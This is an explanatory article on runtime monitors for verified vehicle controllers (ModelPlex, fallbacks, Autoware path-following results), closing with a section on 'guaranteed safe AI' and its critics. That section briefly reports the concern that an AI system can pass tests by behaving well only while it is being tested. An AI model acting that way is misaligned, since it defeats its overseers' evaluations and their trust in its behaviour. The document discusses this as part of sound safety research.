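The road may be icier during a drive than it was in any test, so engineers can also check the model's physical assumptions during the drive. After each step, a monitor checks whether the verified model allows the change between the last two measured states. If it does, the safety proof still applies. If not, the monitor switches control to a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

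It is hard to find a test that is both fast and provably correct. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives one from the model automatically. It starts with a formula in differential dynamic logic that is true exactly when some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. A theorem prover then simplifies this formula until only arithmetic remains, proving each step.

Their running example is a water tank. The tank holds at most m litres, x is the current amount, and the controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds. It may drain at most 1 litre per second, and it may not fill so fast that the tank could overflow before its next turn. With a plus sign for values after the step and t⁺ for the time elapsed, the main conditions are:

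- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank must always contain between 0 and 10 litres. It has 9 litres in it and gets a new command every second. A flow of 0.5 litres per second is allowed, and after a second the tank should contain 9.5 litres. If it contains 9.8, the monitor reports a violation, although nothing has overflowed. A monitor for the safety requirement would report nothing until the tank was too full. Software can sometimes recover from such a late alarm by stopping, but stopping is too late for a car that has already hit a wall.

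A monitor built from an exact equation would raise an alarm at every small deviation, so a practical model includes bounded sensor errors and disturbances, and the monitor allows for them too. Deriving the monitor's conditions requires a theorem prover, but the vehicle can check them with a little arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for earlier models of cruise control, train control and a ground robot, which had up to 16 variables and parameters.

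There are three kinds of ModelPlex monitor, and they act at different moments:

- A controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors or brakes.
- A model monitor checks the physical step after it has happened.
- A prediction monitor checks, before the step, whether the vehicle would stay inside the invariant even if its motion deviated from the plant by a stated amount.

With a controller monitor, the software that drives the car can be unverified, because the monitor discards any command that the verified controller would not allow. This is useful for learned controllers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the same method in a study of rules for self-driving cars.

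### What remains after a violation

If the controller monitor rejects a command, the vehicle has not yet acted on it. The fallback substitutes a verified command, and Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that the invariant still holds.

A violation of the physical model is worse because it has already happened. The same paper proves that the vehicle would have stayed inside the invariant if the fallback had taken over at the start of the bad step, but that step is over. The engineers know that the vehicle was inside the invariant one step ago. If the prediction monitor approved that step and the deviation stayed within the stated amount, the vehicle is still inside. Otherwise, as Mitsch and Platzer explain in the *ModelPlex* article, the fallback is a best effort with no guarantee.

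Suppose the braking car meets the wet road. After a tenth of a second of braking, its speed has fallen by 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.6, and a model monitor that measures speed detects the difference at once. But the fallback is to brake, and the car is already braking as hard as it can. To be safe on this road, it had to start braking about 112 metres from the barrier instead of 75. A prediction monitor could have triggered braking that early, but only if the engineers had specified in advance that braking might be as weak as 4 metres per second squared.

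So a guarantee that still holds after the plant model is violated needs a second, looser model, which also has to be justified. This is still a large gain in practice, because it is much easier to defend the claim that a car always brakes at 4 or better than the claim that it always brakes at exactly 6. The car can also use the tighter model as long as the monitor detects no violation. The airspace protocol described earlier had no such fallback for aircraft that left their reserved blocks.

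A monitor also checks only measurements. If the gap sensor always reads 4 metres too long, the measured gap still shrinks at the right rate, so every step fits the model and the monitor never reports a problem, even though the car hits the barrier. Detecting this fault requires a second sensor or another check on absolute distance. Mitsch and Platzer's later monitors allow for sensor errors, but someone has to specify the largest possible error.

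*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a different response to violations, Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control. This method restricts a learning system to verified actions as long as the world fits the model. When the world stops fitting the model, the system may also try other actions, because the proof no longer shows that the verified ones are safe. An extended version rewards the system for returning to states that the model describes, which makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

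### Monitoring Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, by Daisuke Ishii, applies these ideas to Autoware, a full open-source driving system that researchers and companies use to run self-driving cars. Ishii studied the component that follows a planned path by picking a target point ahead of the car and computing a steering angle and an acceleration.

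The detailed model describes the car's position, heading and speed. It contains sines, cosines and parts of Autoware's code that Ishii leaves as black boxes, so proving anything about it directly is difficult. The abstract model adapts an earlier one for ground robots and describes the target's position (x, y) as seen from the car. If the car has speed v and acceleration a and drives along an arc of curvature k, the equations are

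- dx/dt = v(ky − 1)
- dy/dt = −vkx
- dv/dt = a

The equations contain no trigonometry. The abstract controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that meet two conditions. The first, *Feas*, requires the target to lie close to the arc the car is driving on. The second, *Go*, limits the acceleration and requires enough distance to reach the target speed in time. Ishii proves that the abstract model simulates the detailed one if the car's first state meets a starting condition and all its later commands meet *Feas* and *Go*, so these are the conditions to monitor.

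Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove two properties of the abstract model. First, the car stays within a distance ε of the arc to its target, and its speed is in the intended range whenever it is within ε of the target. Second, if the target is ahead and the car is moving, some sequence of accelerations brings the car to the target at a speed in that range.

Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has more detailed physics. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs. The others yielded about 2,000 to 2,800 stretches of driving per simulator, each ending when the car reached or passed its first target. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

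| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition failed | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| A later condition failed, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition failed, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The verified model covered 84% of the stretches in one simulator and 77% in the other, but only 64% and 44% with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path with an accuracy of about 0.2–0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. These are the tolerances at which the conditions best matched success in both simulators, not limits on the car's error. Some stretches missed the target even at those settings.

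The car reached its target whenever all the conditions held, at every tolerance Ishii tried. This is encouraging, but it does not follow from the proof, which shows only that suitable accelerations exist, not that Autoware uses them. The analysis also left out stretches whose recordings did not cover the whole way to the target.

All the runs used a simulator in place of the car, so the study tests whether Autoware's code fits the abstract model but not whether a real car would. The drop from 84% to 77% with more detailed physics suggests that a real car might fit less well. Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, so no fallback intervened, although the checks are light enough to run during a drive. Ishii leaves collision avoidance for later work.

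### The same premise in "guaranteed safe AI"

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument from vehicles to AI systems in general. They propose that a powerful AI system should come with a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

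Besides the usual limits of testing, they point out that a system can pass tests by behaving well only while it is being tested. A proof also states its assumptions explicitly, so other people can examine and dispute them. The model may be an over-approximation. AI systems could do much of the work of writing models and proofs.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs concern symbols, not physical objects. Dickson adds that the most worrying threats involve biology and human society, which nobody can model well enough, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough either. Anyone can recheck the mathematics in a proof about a machine, but only an inspection can show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

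Dickson's objection is a strong argument against a guarantee for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because no test bench exists for such a system. It is much weaker when a system acts only through a few measurable channels, such as a valve or a brake, because engineers can set cautious limits on those channels and monitor them.

Progress by 2026 has been uneven in this way. Proofs have become easier to produce; for example, a language model proved five difficult problems in KeYmaera X. The evidence about physical systems is on a smaller scale, since the 2026 studies described here cover one brake, one industrial robot and a path-following program in simulation. The brake alone would need hundreds of tests to support a 99% guarantee about hard stops on the same bench.
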